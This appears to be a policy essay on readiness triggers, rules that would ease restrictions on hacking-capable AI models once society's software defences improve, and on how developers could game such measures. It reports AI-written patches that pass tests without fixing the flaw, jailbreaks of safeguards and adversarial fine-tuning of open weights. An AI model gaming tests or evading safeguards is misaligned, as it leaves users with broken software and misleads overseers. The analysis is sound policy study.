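Most of the tests that AI developers face today examine a model. A government could also examine the society that has to cope with it. It might, for example, keep models that are good at breaking into computers away from the public until hospitals, banks and power companies had repaired enough of their software. To do this it would need a readiness measure, a number meant to show how well society can defend itself against misuse of AI. A readiness trigger is a rule that eases the restrictions once the number reaches a set level:

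ease the restrictions when R ≥ T

R is the readiness measure and T is the threshold. If R is the share of known serious software flaws that have a fix, T might be 80%.

A readiness trigger is attractive because it would end restrictions meant to give defenders time once the defenders had used that time. Companies would know what they were waiting for, and the public would not have to rely on an official's impression that defenses had improved. But it would be an unusual approval test, because it would ease restrictions for every developer at once, mostly because of repairs other people had made, whereas a carmaker passes or fails with its own car.

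### Proposals and practice so far

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner notes that AI capabilities quickly become cheaper to reproduce. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later. A permanent ban on a dangerous capability would therefore have to cover more and more people, and would become more invasive and less effective.

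Toner calls the period between a capability's first appearance and its general availability an "adaptation buffer", and suggests using it to prepare. Governments could train power grid operators, screen orders for synthetic DNA or stockpile protective equipment. She supports delaying open releases for a while to lengthen the buffer. But the buffer ends when the capability spreads, even if no one has prepared, so it works like a deadline and doesn't depend on any measure of readiness.

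*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) called for more attention to adaptation, alongside restrictions on what AI can do. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has argued since 2023 for "defensive accelerationism", or speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers. Both address where to direct effort, but neither sets a level of defence at which restrictions should end.

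Anthropic has come closer in practice, by giving defenders access to a strong model before everyone else. In April 2026 it announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans, and that it would not release the model generally. Instead, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven partners, including Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations could use the model to find and repair flaws in important software. Wider release would depend on better safeguards to "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs", not on how many flaws the partners had repaired.

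On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the addition of about 150 organisations and stated that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet developed the safeguards needed for general release. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5 but with more safeguards, which it called "robust enough for a general release". Separate AI systems detect risky requests and pass them to a weaker model. Outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats the safeguards, though Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic had been working on the safeguards for months, so they may well have become ready that week. But Anthropic had both set the condition and decided that it was met,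 and outsiders had no number to check.

The US government then imposed its own restriction in mid-June, banning foreign nationals from using the two models, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government relaxed the controls after working with the company for two weeks to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that passing a review with unknown standards may depend at least as much on good relations with the government as on safety.

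Anthropic has offered security professionals three tiers of access since October (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic tried 50 simulated attacks at each level. The generally available model blocked all of them at the first prompt. The lowest tier blocked 46, and the middle tier blocked none and completed 34. These tiers ease restrictions for particular users, regardless of the state of society's defences.

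That same month, Anthropic (2026) wrote that Glasswing's partners had found many flaws but that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". Anthropic did not specify what reduction would be sufficient, and it had released Fable 5 four months earlier. None of these proposals and programmes has a numerical trigger, so examining how one might go wrong requires constructing an example.

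### One ledger, five measures

Anthropic publishes a ledger that could supply the numbers. It covers flaws that the company's models have found in open-source software, the free, shared code that most other software depends on. Anthropic reports these flaws to the maintainers, often volunteers, who look after each project's code.

VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, analysed the ledger's update of 2 November 2026. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that the models had produced 37,966 findings, 7,349 of them in the ledger. VulnCheck's researcher, Patrick Garrity, excluded 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries. Of the remaining 5,276 flaws, 217 had been fixed, 4,866 were with the maintainers, and Anthropic had yet to report 193. Anthropic's (2026) summary dashboard for the programme shows almost the same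 total for reported flaws, 5,087, but lists 629 with a published fix.

A regulator could build at least five readiness measures from these figures:

| Readiness measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of flaws in the ledger that Anthropic has reported | 5,083 ÷ 5,276 | 96% |
| Share of reported flaws that maintainers have acknowledged | 3,635 ÷ 5,087 | 71% |
| Share of reported flaws with a published fix | 629 ÷ 5,087 | 12% |
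| Share of reported flaws that the ledger lists as fixed | 217 ÷ 5,083 | 4.3% |
| Share of all findings that the ledger lists as fixed | 217 ÷ 37,966 | 0.6% |

With a threshold of 90%, the first measure would already have eased the restrictions, while the fourth would still be far below the threshold. A regulator could justify using either measure. Reporting a flaw is progress because defenders can't fix a flaw they don't know about, but an attacker can use a reported flaw just as well as an unreported one until somebody fixes it.

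The figures 629 and 217 differ because they are defined differently. Anthropic's figure of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have published a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two sources and found that the 217 are those of the 629 that also have the status "fixed" in the ledger.

Whether the share of flaws patched rose or fell depends on which figures are used. In May, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quoted 97 patched flaws out of 1,596 reported, or 6%. By November the same measure had doubled to 12%. But in September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted 202 flaws marked as fixed and 2,096 more reported, which puts the share fixed at 8.8%. On that measure, the share had halved by November, because Anthropic had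 reported so many new flaws. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) notes that the ledger gained only 15 fixes in those two months and calls the overall record a "staggering failure". Over the same two updates, Anthropic's own count of patched flaws rose from 421 to 629.

None of the five measures shows how safe anyone's computer is. A published fix may not be widely installed, as Anthropic acknowledges on its dashboard, and nobody knows how many flaws the models have missed. The ledger also leaves out what Glasswing's partners find in their own products. Citing a survey of some of those partners, Todd reports that they found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, but that fewer than half disclosed how many they had patched.

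### How a measure could reach its threshold

If a government nevertheless chose to measure the share of serious reported flaws that have a fix, and set the threshold at 80%, somebody would have to decide which flaws were serious. Garrity found that, among the flaws both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high and the maintainers only 51.3%. For every 1,000 such flaws, the threshold would require 732 fixes under Claude's ratings and 411 under the maintainers'. Switching to the maintainers' ratings would remove more than 300 required fixes. That might be the right decision, since maintainers know their software and Claude seems to exaggerate severity.

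A rule would also have to specify how to count reports that turn out to be wrong. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that he had published, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were minor and nine were awaiting assessment. If the measure were the share of reports "resolved", rejections alone would put curl at 56% (19 ÷ 34) before any repairs.

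Even an honest correction can change the measure. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that in November the company stopped counting reported flaws that duplicated its own earlier findings. Removing the duplicates was clearly correct, but if all 1,654 had been among the reported flaws, it would have raised the share marked as fixed from 3.2% to 4.3% without any more flaws being fixed.

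Fixing the easy cases first would move it much further. Suppose 4,000 of 5,000 flaws take two hours each to repair, and the other 1,000 are deep in old industrial software and take 200 hours each. Repairing only the easy flaws would meet the 80% threshold after 8,000 hours, about 4% of the 208,000 hours needed to repair all 5,000. Any sensible team would start this way, and no one would have to falsify anything. But the restrictions would end with all 1,000 hard flaws unrepaired, including any in power stations and waterworks.

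A developer can also meet the threshold by waiting until after the review to report flaws, just as a bank waits until January to buy back its bonds. Suppose maintainers have fixed 3,500 of 5,000 reported flaws and will fix 500 more in the three months before the review. The measure will reach 80% if nobody reports any new flaws, but only 67% (4,000 ÷ 6,000) if the developer reports another 1,000. The developer would have a plausible excuse for waiting, since Anthropic already has confirmed flaws that it has not reported because it lacks the capacity, and it updates the ledger in occasional large batches.

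Maintainers under pressure could also ask an AI model for quick repairs. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two leading models write patches for six serious and complicated flaws. Few patches closed every known way of exploiting the flaw without making mistaken changes to how the program behaved. Some added code that satisfied the tests without removing the cause. Models would probably do better on simpler flaws, but a regulator that counted patches would include the bad ones.

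Nothing suggests that Anthropic has done any of this to improve its figures. No restriction depends on its ledger, and it has published its definitions and a warning that patches are a lagging indicator. It also publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding in the ledger and never removes one, so it would be hard to delete an awkward entry unnoticed. But the choices that could improve the figures would all still be available if billions of dollars depended on the result.

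### The argument that developers would game it

The case for expecting gaming has four premises:

1. The easing of restrictions depends on a readiness measure.
2. Some parties gain from the easing.
3. They can move the measure more cheaply than they can improve society's real defences.
4. Others discover this slowly, or do not punish it.

If all four hold, those parties have an incentive to game the measure. They may not act on it, since people also have scruples and reputations to protect.

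The first premise does not yet hold for any developer, because no rule eases AI restrictions when a readiness measure is met. For now, a developer that wants a restriction lifted has to persuade the officials or executives who decide. A published measure might reduce the pressure on them, since they could point to the number. But it would also make some numbers that now interest only specialists valuable to developers.

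### Who gains from easing

Developers that sell access to their models have the clearest interest in easing restrictions. Only a few hundred organisations can buy access to a model while it is restricted, but anyone can afterwards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that Fable 5 cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models, previously its best generally available ones. Investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Bove observes that the risk of the government switching off Anthropic's models could hinder the share sale.

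But these developers do not need every restriction to end. They can put safeguards around a model, watch how customers use it and withdraw it if something goes wrong, as Anthropic did in June. Such a developer might prefer a rule that eased restrictions early on models released with safeguards and kept them for longer on open weights, because free open-weight models would take some of its customers.

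Developers that release open weights cannot offer the same reassurance. Anyone who has a model's parameters can run it without the developer's filters or train its refusals away. If a government considers a capability dangerous, a readiness trigger may be the only way for these developers to release a model that has it. They collect no access fees from people who download the weights, so they benefit less directly, perhaps by selling hosting or attracting engineers. But the trigger could determine whether they are allowed to release their best models at all.

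Advocates with no product have the weakest financial motive. A university researcher may want to study the strongest models without asking a company's permission, and a campaigner may want to win an argument, but neither has a product to release once the threshold is met. People's interests also don't reliably determine what they say. Willison, an independent programmer, had no access to Mythos Preview, but he wrote of the restriction, "I can live with that", and called the extra time for trusted teams a reasonable trade-off.

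### Who can move the measure

The third premise is the weakest. Volkswagen controlled the software in its own cars, and Celotex chose the wall that was tested, but a developer that applies to release an AI model does not control society's readiness. The flaws in Anthropic's ledger are spread over 680 projects. The projects' maintainers decide when to fix them, and thousands of other organisations decide when to install the fixes. A developer would have even less control over a measure based on DNA screening or stocks of protective equipment.

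A developer that gamed the readiness measure would share any gains with its competitors. Suppose that earlier easing is worth €1 billion to the whole industry, and that pushing the measure over the threshold costs €80 million. A developer that expects 5% of the gain would receive €50 million, so it would not try. One that expects 20% would receive €200 million, so it might. A carmaker that cheats on a crash test does not share the gains in this way, because it wins approval only for its own car.

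But a trade association can solve this problem by sharing the cost, and influencing a definition costs little. The carmakers that lobbied over the charging assumption for plug-in hybrids did not control how people charge them either, so their campaign is a closer precedent than Volkswagen for what might happen to a readiness trigger. The lobbying would take place in consultations on whether "fixed" means published or installed, and whether the threshold should be 80% or 70%.

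Developers that sell access also control some of the data. In Anthropic's programme, the company's models find the flaws and give them their first severity ratings, and the company decides how many to report and when. A government that used such a ledger would rely on an applicant for both the number of flaws reported and the number fixed. It would also penalise thorough searches, because each new report lowers the share of flaws that are fixed until someone fixes that flaw too, so a developer could improve its figure by searching less thoroughly.

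The same position lets a developer improve real defences. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits when it launched Glasswing. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced another $35 million in credits for organizations that help open-source maintainers, partly to patch flaws in widely used projects. A readiness trigger would give other developers a reason to do the same. If the measure was hard to fake and close to the threshold, paying for repairs might be their cheapest way to reach that threshold.

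Money can't remove every obstacle, though. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported in October that people had been able to check only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws. By then the company had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for them, which speeds up reporting but leaves the checking to the maintainers. Anyone judging readiness by the number of reports would have seen a sharp improvement.

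Open-weight developers have less of this kind of influence unless they also run a large search for flaws. Advocates have almost no influence over the data, but they can write articles, answer consultations and testify to legislators, which are ordinary parts of politics. A think tank that argues for a lower threshold is trying to change the rule, and it would be unfair to call that gaming unless it misrepresents the evidence.

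### Discovery and punishment

On the fourth premise, a public ledger is easier to check than a car's software. VulnCheck published its criticism a week after the November update, whereas Volkswagen's defeat device went undetected for years. A developer that reported fake fixes would run a serious risk of being caught, because anyone can inspect open-source code.

The softer methods are visible but carry no penalty, because no law forbids a developer from arguing for a generous definition or maintainers from starting with the easy repairs. Holding back reports until after a review would be harder to prove, since the developer could blame a staff shortage. Outsiders can inspect repairs only in open-source software. For other software, they would have to rely on what a bank or hospital tells them.

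Real attacks would be a poor way to discover that a readiness figure was too high. VulnCheck had traced 442 officially catalogued flaws to Anthropic by November and knew of attackers exploiting only two of them. With so little exploitation, thousands of flaws could remain unrepaired for a long time without anyone noticing that the figure was wrong. Attackers waiting for a stronger model would also give no sign until they had one.

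The argument therefore applies best to large developers that sell access, because they have the most to gain and supply some of the data. Developers of open-weight models have a strong incentive but limited means, which would mostly consist of lobbying. The argument hardly applies to advocates with no product.

### Replies from supporters of open weights

Supporters of open weights can answer that their models are the easiest to check, because anyone can download and test them, as users did with Llama 4. This is a good reply to the charge that open developers would hide something about a model. It does not help much with a readiness trigger, because the uncertainty there is about the state of everyone else's defences. The public also cannot test the weights until the developer has released them.

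People who want fewer restrictions also have reasons that have nothing to do with gaming a measure. Open models let researchers work without a company's permission and give customers an alternative to a few large suppliers. The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, argues that hardening and monitoring the systems people use becomes more important as models spread, and that concentrating on nonproliferation could weaken American national security. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute accepts that AI poses misuse risks but emphasises the burden of extraordinary government measures. It points out that controlling nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and that those controls were enforceable because the weapons depend on enriched uranium. These arguments could be right even if everyone who makes them would profit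 from easing restrictions.

There are also incentives to understate readiness. A developer with a successful restricted programme might want its open competitors to wait longer, and officials might want to keep their influence over companies. Groups that campaign for restrictions have a reason to choose the most pessimistic measure. The dispute over Anthropic's ledger shows how ordinary such incentives are, though all three sets of figures involved may be accurate. Anthropic sells the models that find the flaws and publicises 629 patches. VulnCheck prefers the figure of 217, and Cornelißen notes that it sells vulnerability data and ended its article with an advertisement for its own products. Cornelißen runs a small AI search for flaws himself and reports that maintainers have fixed 80% of what it found.

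Rival interests can help because each side has a reason to expose the other's tricks, but they do not necessarily cancel out. If the companies that want easing have more money and better data than the people who want delay, the measure will probably come to favour the companies.

### Released weights cannot be recalled

A mistaken approval is easier to correct for a car than for an open model. After the diesel scandal, regulators could stop sales and order repairs to cars whose owners they could trace. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the day of the American order, and later restored it. A developer that has released weights can take down its own copy, but neither it nor a court can delete the copies on other people's computers.

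Suppose a readiness figure is wrong and criminals use a newly available model to do €100 million of extra damage a month. If the model runs only on the developer's servers and the government discovers the mistake after three months, it can limit the damage to about €300 million. If the weights are public, the damage continues until defences catch up, which would total €2.4 billion if that took two years. A fine might deter the next developer, but it couldn't recall the published weights.

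An open model can also become more dangerous after its release. Toner mentions that someone could discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. A threshold that was adequate at release would then be too low, and the government could no longer restrict the model.

Supporters of open weights can fairly reply that the two-year figure assumes nobody else would have released a similar model. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards. If an equally capable open model would have appeared six months later anyway, the mistaken release causes only six months of extra damage, or €600 million in the example. Irreversibility is therefore less worrying in a fast-moving field. The case for waiting until a measure reaches a high threshold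 is also weaker, since the capability may spread before then.

### How OpenAI tested its own open model

In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two models called gpt-oss, a release it could not undo. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI reasons that developers should test both an open model as released and the versions an attacker could feasibly make from it, because malicious users could increase the model's harmful capabilities.

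Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how OpenAI did so. They acted as attackers and fine-tuned gpt-oss, or trained it further, to make it as capable as they could in two dangerous fields. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating threats and trained the model on them with access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on "capture the flag" challenges, which involve breaking into a system to find hidden text.

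The modified model did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that was itself below the company's "High" risk level in both fields. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology, but did not advance it substantially. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored about as well. An internal advisory group reviewed the work and agreed that the modified model had not reached the "High" level. Wallace and colleagues write that the results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

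OpenAI deliberately made a more dangerous model for its test than the one it released. This is close to the opposite of submitting a special specimen, as Kingspan did when it made better foam for its test than it sold. OpenAI also had more computing power and expertise than most criminals, which makes the result more reassuring.

Even so, the company that wanted to release the model chose the fields, the attacks and the standard of comparison. OpenAI kept the modified versions private, for good reason, so outsiders could not examine the most dangerous ones. The "worst case" was also only the worst that its researchers achieved with the methods of 2025, and attackers can keep working on the same weights for years with better methods.

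The comparison with other open models could also become a problem if a regulator adopted it as a rule. If the rule let each new release be 5% more capable than the best open model before it, ten releases in a row could raise capability by 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63) without any of them advancing the frontier substantially. OpenAI's other comparison guards against this, because the "High" level does not rise with each release.

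A sound decision depends on both how dangerous a model could become, which OpenAI's study examined, and how much danger society can handle, which a readiness trigger is meant to measure. Defences that are adequate against gpt-oss may be useless against an open model as capable as Mythos. The measure can also go out of date without anyone manipulating it, because even after maintainers have fixed 80% of the flaws on a list, a stronger model can find flaws that were never on it.

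## Which tests are harder to game

No government has adopted a readiness trigger yet, so whoever designs the first one can learn from regulators who had to fix their tests after firms gamed them. European regulators moved part of the car test out of the laboratory. American bank supervisors argued for a decade about how much of a test to keep secret, and in 2026 they decided to keep very little of it secret.

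### Testing cars on the road

Since September 2017, new car models in the European Union have had to pass an emissions test on real roads as well as one in the laboratory. *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023), a brief by scientists at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes how portable equipment on the car measures its exhaust while somebody drives it on ordinary roads. The trip follows no fixed sequence of speeds, so software like Volkswagen's has no stored speed curve to match it against, and engineers can't tune the engine to a known half-hour sequence.

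Portable equipment is less precise than laboratory equipment, so the rules for road tests allow for error. The laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides from a diesel car is 80 mg/km. The first cars to take the road test could emit 2.1 times as much, or 168 mg/km, and still pass. The allowance fell to 1.43 times the limit (114 mg/km) from 2020 and to 1.1 times (88 mg/km) in September 2023.

That was still a big improvement. Before the road test became compulsory, the ICCT estimated that diesels on the road emitted five to seven times the limit on average. The Joint Research Centre has tested 117 cars on the road since 2015. About 90 of them had been through the new approval test, and all of these met the road limits in the conditions the rules cover.

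The Commission's scientists are not neutral judges of the road test, because the Commission helped create it, but roadside measurements agree with theirs. TU Dresden's *3 Lessons from the diesel emission scandal* (2025) uses remote-sensor readings of passing cars across Europe between 2013 and 2023. For a long time, each new generation of diesels had emitted more nitrogen oxides, even as the limits tightened. After the road test began, new diesels' emissions fell close to those of petrol cars. Lawsuits and closer official checks began around the same time and may have helped, but the timing makes the road test the most likely main cause.

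The road test also applies only within set ranges of temperature, altitude and driving style, and manufacturers know the ranges. Before the test began, Peter Mock of the ICCT warned that it did not fully cover normal driving. Transport & Environment (2018) reported that many of the new diesels were not clean, particularly when customers drove them. A manufacturer can still let the emissions controls weaken outside the ranges, but it now has to make them work across a large part of ordinary driving, which costs much more than passing one known test cycle.

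### Adjusting CO2 targets with fuel meters

The road test covers nitrogen oxides and particles, but manufacturers still depend on the laboratory result for CO2. Readings from the fuel meters in new cars could correct that result. According to the European Environment Agency's *Real world emissions for cars and vans*, the Commission is legally required to publish a method by 31 December 2026 for adjusting each manufacturer's CO2 figures from 2030, and to say whether it is feasible. The ICCT (2024) recommended a mechanism to stop the gap between laboratory and real-world emissions from growing. Díaz and colleagues think it could start in 2027, with the regulator lowering a manufacturer's target in proportion to any growth in its gap.

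Suppose a manufacturer has a target of 93.6 g/km, and its gap grows from 18% to 24%. The new target would be

93.6 × 1.18 ÷ 1.24 ≈ 89.1 g/km

A carmaker whose cars exactly met the old target would now owe about €430 per car at the current fine. Tuning a car to the laboratory test would gain the carmaker nothing, because its target would tighten by every gram saved only in the laboratory.

The mechanism would not correct the original 18% gap. A manufacturer with a wide gap in the starting year would keep that advantage, and every manufacturer would have a reason to widen its gap that year, much as some inflated their first WLTP results. The gap also depends on drivers, so a manufacturer that began selling more company cars might get a tighter target without having done anything wrong.

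The meters could be gamed too, though nobody has had much reason to tamper with one so far, because no fine depends on its readings. Manufacturers collect most of the readings themselves, and new models approved under the Euro 7 standard, which took effect on 29 November 2026, have to send theirs to the manufacturer wirelessly. Manufacturers must prove that the meters are accurate, and member states collect some readings at periodic inspections, which can be compared with the manufacturers' data.

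### Averages in place of a single date

Window dressing depends on knowing the measurement date. The invented bank that sold €10 billion of bonds raised its CET1 ratio from 12.0% to 13.3% on 31 December. If supervisors used the average of its risk-weighted assets over the last 92 days of the year, and the bank went without the bonds for only ten of those days, its ratio would be 12.1%. To report 13.3%, it would have to go without them for the whole quarter, which would actually make it safer during that time.

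An average takes longer to show bad news. A bank that bought a lot of risky assets in December would spend months looking safer than it was. Supervisors would also need daily figures, which cost more to collect and check.

A supervisor can instead leave the test date open. The Federal Reserve's stress test includes a sudden market crash, the "global market shock", for banks with large trading businesses. *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability*, a memo by Federal Reserve staff (Aiken, Williams and colleagues, 2025), says the rules allow the shock to be applied to positions on any date from 1 October to 1 March, and proposes a wider range. If banks don't know the date in advance, they have to look safe across the whole range of possible dates. Under the final rules, these banks face two different market shocks a year, and the one with the larger losses counts, according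 to 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. This makes a hedge that pays off in only one kind of crash worth less.

The same reform contains another kind of averaging, which does little against window dressing. From 2028, a bank's capital requirement will depend on the average of its last two annual results. The Federal Reserve expects the changes to reduce yearly swings in requirements by about half, but a bank that window-dresses before every test will still have a flattering average. The staff's plan to move the starting date from 31 December to 30 September would separate the test from other year-end adjustments, but banks would still know the date in advance.

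### The Federal Reserve publishes its models

On September 30, 2026, the Federal Reserve's board voted 6 to 1 to finalise the reform (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Under the reform, the public can comment every year on the scenarios and on material changes to the models. Under the staff's proposal, a change is material if it would move any bank's CET1 ratio after the hypothetical recession by at least 0.2 percentage points, or the average bank's by at least 0.1.

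The Federal Reserve disclosed its stress test models in stages. Until 2018 it gave only a broad description of them, according to Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020). From 2019 it revealed more about some equations and showed how the models would treat hypothetical loan portfolios. In October 2025 it published the full equations, including the coefficients.

Aiken and colleagues give several reasons for publishing. The test determines how much capital a bank must hold, so the public should be able to check that it is fair. Academics and analysts can find errors, banks can see in advance how a new line of business would change their requirement, and investors can better judge a bank's risks. Guynn argues in *Dynamism and transparency in stress testing* that unnecessary secrecy will eventually undermine the Federal Reserve's political legitimacy and independence. There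 was also legal pressure: in December 2024, trade groups for banks such as JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs sued for more transparency and a say in the rules. The Federal Reserve had announced its plan to revise the test that same month, so the suit was not the only cause.

Governor Michael Barr cast the vote against. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, had set out ten objections, and gaming was among the first. The American formula makes that objection more serious than it may seem:

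capital buffer = starting CET1 ratio − lowest CET1 ratio in the scenario + a year's planned dividends

Selling bonds before the test would not lower the invented bank's buffer, since its capital ratio would still fall by 6 points. The bank could lower the buffer by moving into assets for which the official models project unduly low losses, and it could identify those assets because the models are published. Suppose the bank believes that two kinds of loan would each lose 9% in a recession, but the Federal Reserve's model projects only 4% for one of them. If the bank had €100 billion of risk-weighted assets, moving €20 billion from the other kind of loan into that one would cut projected losses by €1 billion and the buffer by a full percentage point, though the bank would be no safer by its own estimate.

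Barr also expects a "one-way ratchet", because banks will object to whatever raises their requirements and ignore whatever lowers them. Say a model has ten errors worth 0.2 points each, five too harsh and five too lenient, which cancel out. If banks get three of the harsh ones corrected, the requirement ends up 0.6 points too low, although every correction was right. Academics could point out the lenient errors, but they have much less money at stake and no staff for the job.

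His third main objection is that the decision is hard to reverse. If the drawbacks of disclosure turn out to outweigh the benefits, the Federal Reserve can't "un-disclose" a model; it can only replace it, and a material replacement has to go through public comment first. The staff memo concedes that publication could delay changes while risks build up, and that it could produce a "model monoculture" in which banks rely on the official model instead of their own.

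The two sides also disagree about how much the changes would affect capital requirements. Barr calculates that the new models for credit, market and operational risk would have left projected capital ratios about 1 percentage point higher in the 2024 and 2025 tests, or roughly $115 billion. The Federal Reserve says that a change to its model of bank revenues largely offsets this and that overall requirements will barely change. Barr doubts that the offset will last, because the revenue model relies on estimates from the banks.

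It is too early to say who is right about gaming. *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the largest banks' capital fell less in the June 2026 test than in any year since 2020. The cause could be softer models, safer banks, or the scenario, which Barr had already placed at the mild end. The result did not affect capital requirements because the board had frozen them, a decision Barr also opposed in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (2026). Better evidence of gaming would be banks moving, over the next few years, into assets that the published models treat leniently.

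### When secrecy helps

In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) uses speeding drivers to work out when an authority should announce what it is going to check. Suppose the police can watch 10 km of a 100 km road, and the fine is €200 for each kilometre on which they catch a driver speeding. If they keep the location secret, speeding costs an average of €20 per kilometre, so a driver who gains €10 per kilometre from speeding will obey the limit everywhere, and one who gains €50 will speed everywhere. If the police announce the location, both drivers will slow down for those 10 km and speed on the other 90.

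Secrecy is therefore better than an announcement when obeying is cheap compared with the expected fine, and worse when it is expensive. Lazear applies this to schools, arguing that pupils who find learning hard should know exactly what the test will cover, because they might otherwise give up, while more able pupils will learn more if they don't know. Teachers do respond to what they can predict. *“Teaching to the Test” in the NCLB Era* (2014) found that American pupils did better on the skills that earlier state tests had examined most often.

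For a regulator with penalties as weak as those in California's SB 53, Lazear's argument favours announcing a few important requirements and checking all of them. But the drivers in his example really do slow down where they know the police are watching, whereas Volkswagen used its advance knowledge of the emissions test to make its cars only appear to comply.

In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, Leitner and Williams (2023) consider a drawback of secrecy that Lazear's drivers don't face, since here the authority may be wrong. In their model, a bank knows its own risks better than the regulator does, but wants to take more risk than is good for society. If the regulator publishes its stress-test model, the bank buys assets that the model wrongly rates as safe. If the regulator keeps it secret, the bank may turn down a loan it knows is sound because it fears the model rates the loan as dangerous.

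The regulator can sometimes solve the second problem by keeping the model secret and making the test easier, so that banks worry less about failing. This fails when banks differ a lot and all face the same pass mark. An easier test that reassures cautious banks also lets reckless ones take more risk, so publishing the model is better in that case. The Federal Reserve is in a somewhat similar position because it tests credit-card lenders and Wall Street trading firms by common rules. The theory therefore gives its reform some support.

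A regulator could also disclose its model partially. As the summary from Duke University explains, it could tell a bank only when the model rates an asset as very safe. A bank that hears nothing learns that the rating is lower and avoids the asset. Combined with a hard test, this works best for banks that don't much mind failing. The invented portfolios that the Federal Reserve published from 2019 were also a partial disclosure, but they could have backfired by giving every bank the same template to copy.

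### Testers, surprise inspections and penalties

A manufacturer can game a test with a special specimen only if it supplies the specimen. A laboratory that buys a car from a dealer won't get one with notched door linings. In Europe, the Joint Research Centre now does something similar for emissions. It chooses cars already in use, based on their technology, sales and manufacturer, and tests them at public expense. An approval authority can't do this for a model that isn't on sale yet, so these checks can only supplement the approval test.

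A tester paid by the firms it tests can lose customers by being strict, as the fire-testing company BRE had reason to fear. Firms could instead pay into a common fund, which the regulator would use to hire testers and assign them. This would remove the fear of losing a client, but it wouldn't prevent the kind of incompetence that got Kingspan's foam past a rural inspector.

Independent testers also need someone to act on what they find. The Joint Research Centre's tests had shown excess nitrogen oxides from diesels since 2012, three years before the Volkswagen scandal. A European Parliament inquiry later blamed both weak test procedures and weak enforcement.

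Surprise inspections are harder to game because a firm can't save its good behavior for when it is being checked. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a firm that reports a figure about its AI system twelve times over six years. When the firm knew which four reports the auditor would check, it told the truth in those and added 5 percentage points to the other eight, and the auditor never caught it. When the auditor picked the four at random and kept the choice private, it caught the firm in all 30 runs, whether the firm exaggerated in every report or only in reports it guessed would go unchecked.

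The firm had another way to escape, which was to base its report on fewer cases. The simulated auditor raised an alarm when

|reported share − true share| > 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the reported share and n the number of cases behind it. With p at 50%, the margin is 3.1 points for 1,000 cases and 9.8 points for 100. An exaggeration of 5 points therefore stands out in the larger sample and disappears in the smaller one, however often the auditor checks. Requiring at least 500 cases exposed the trick at the first check, but the same rule would flag an honest firm that simply had few cases.

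Frequent checks also raise more false alarms against honest firms. Random error sets off a false alarm in about 5% of checks, so four checks give an honest firm a 19% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95⁴). A stricter rule kept that chance to 6.5% or less, but it took an average of 4.2 rounds, up from 2.7, to catch a firm that reported the most flattering of five estimates. Burnat and Davidson's firms have no profits to gain or fines to avoid, and their auditor knows the true figure exactly, so the results show which tricks a rule can catch but not how often real firms try them.

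Rare random checks deter gaming only if penalties are high. If the hypothetical manufacturer that saves €290 million by gaming had a 5% chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed €5.8 billion to deter it. A government that can't credibly threaten a penalty that large has to inspect more often.

### Designing a readiness trigger

A readiness trigger could use most of these remedies, though each would need some adapting.

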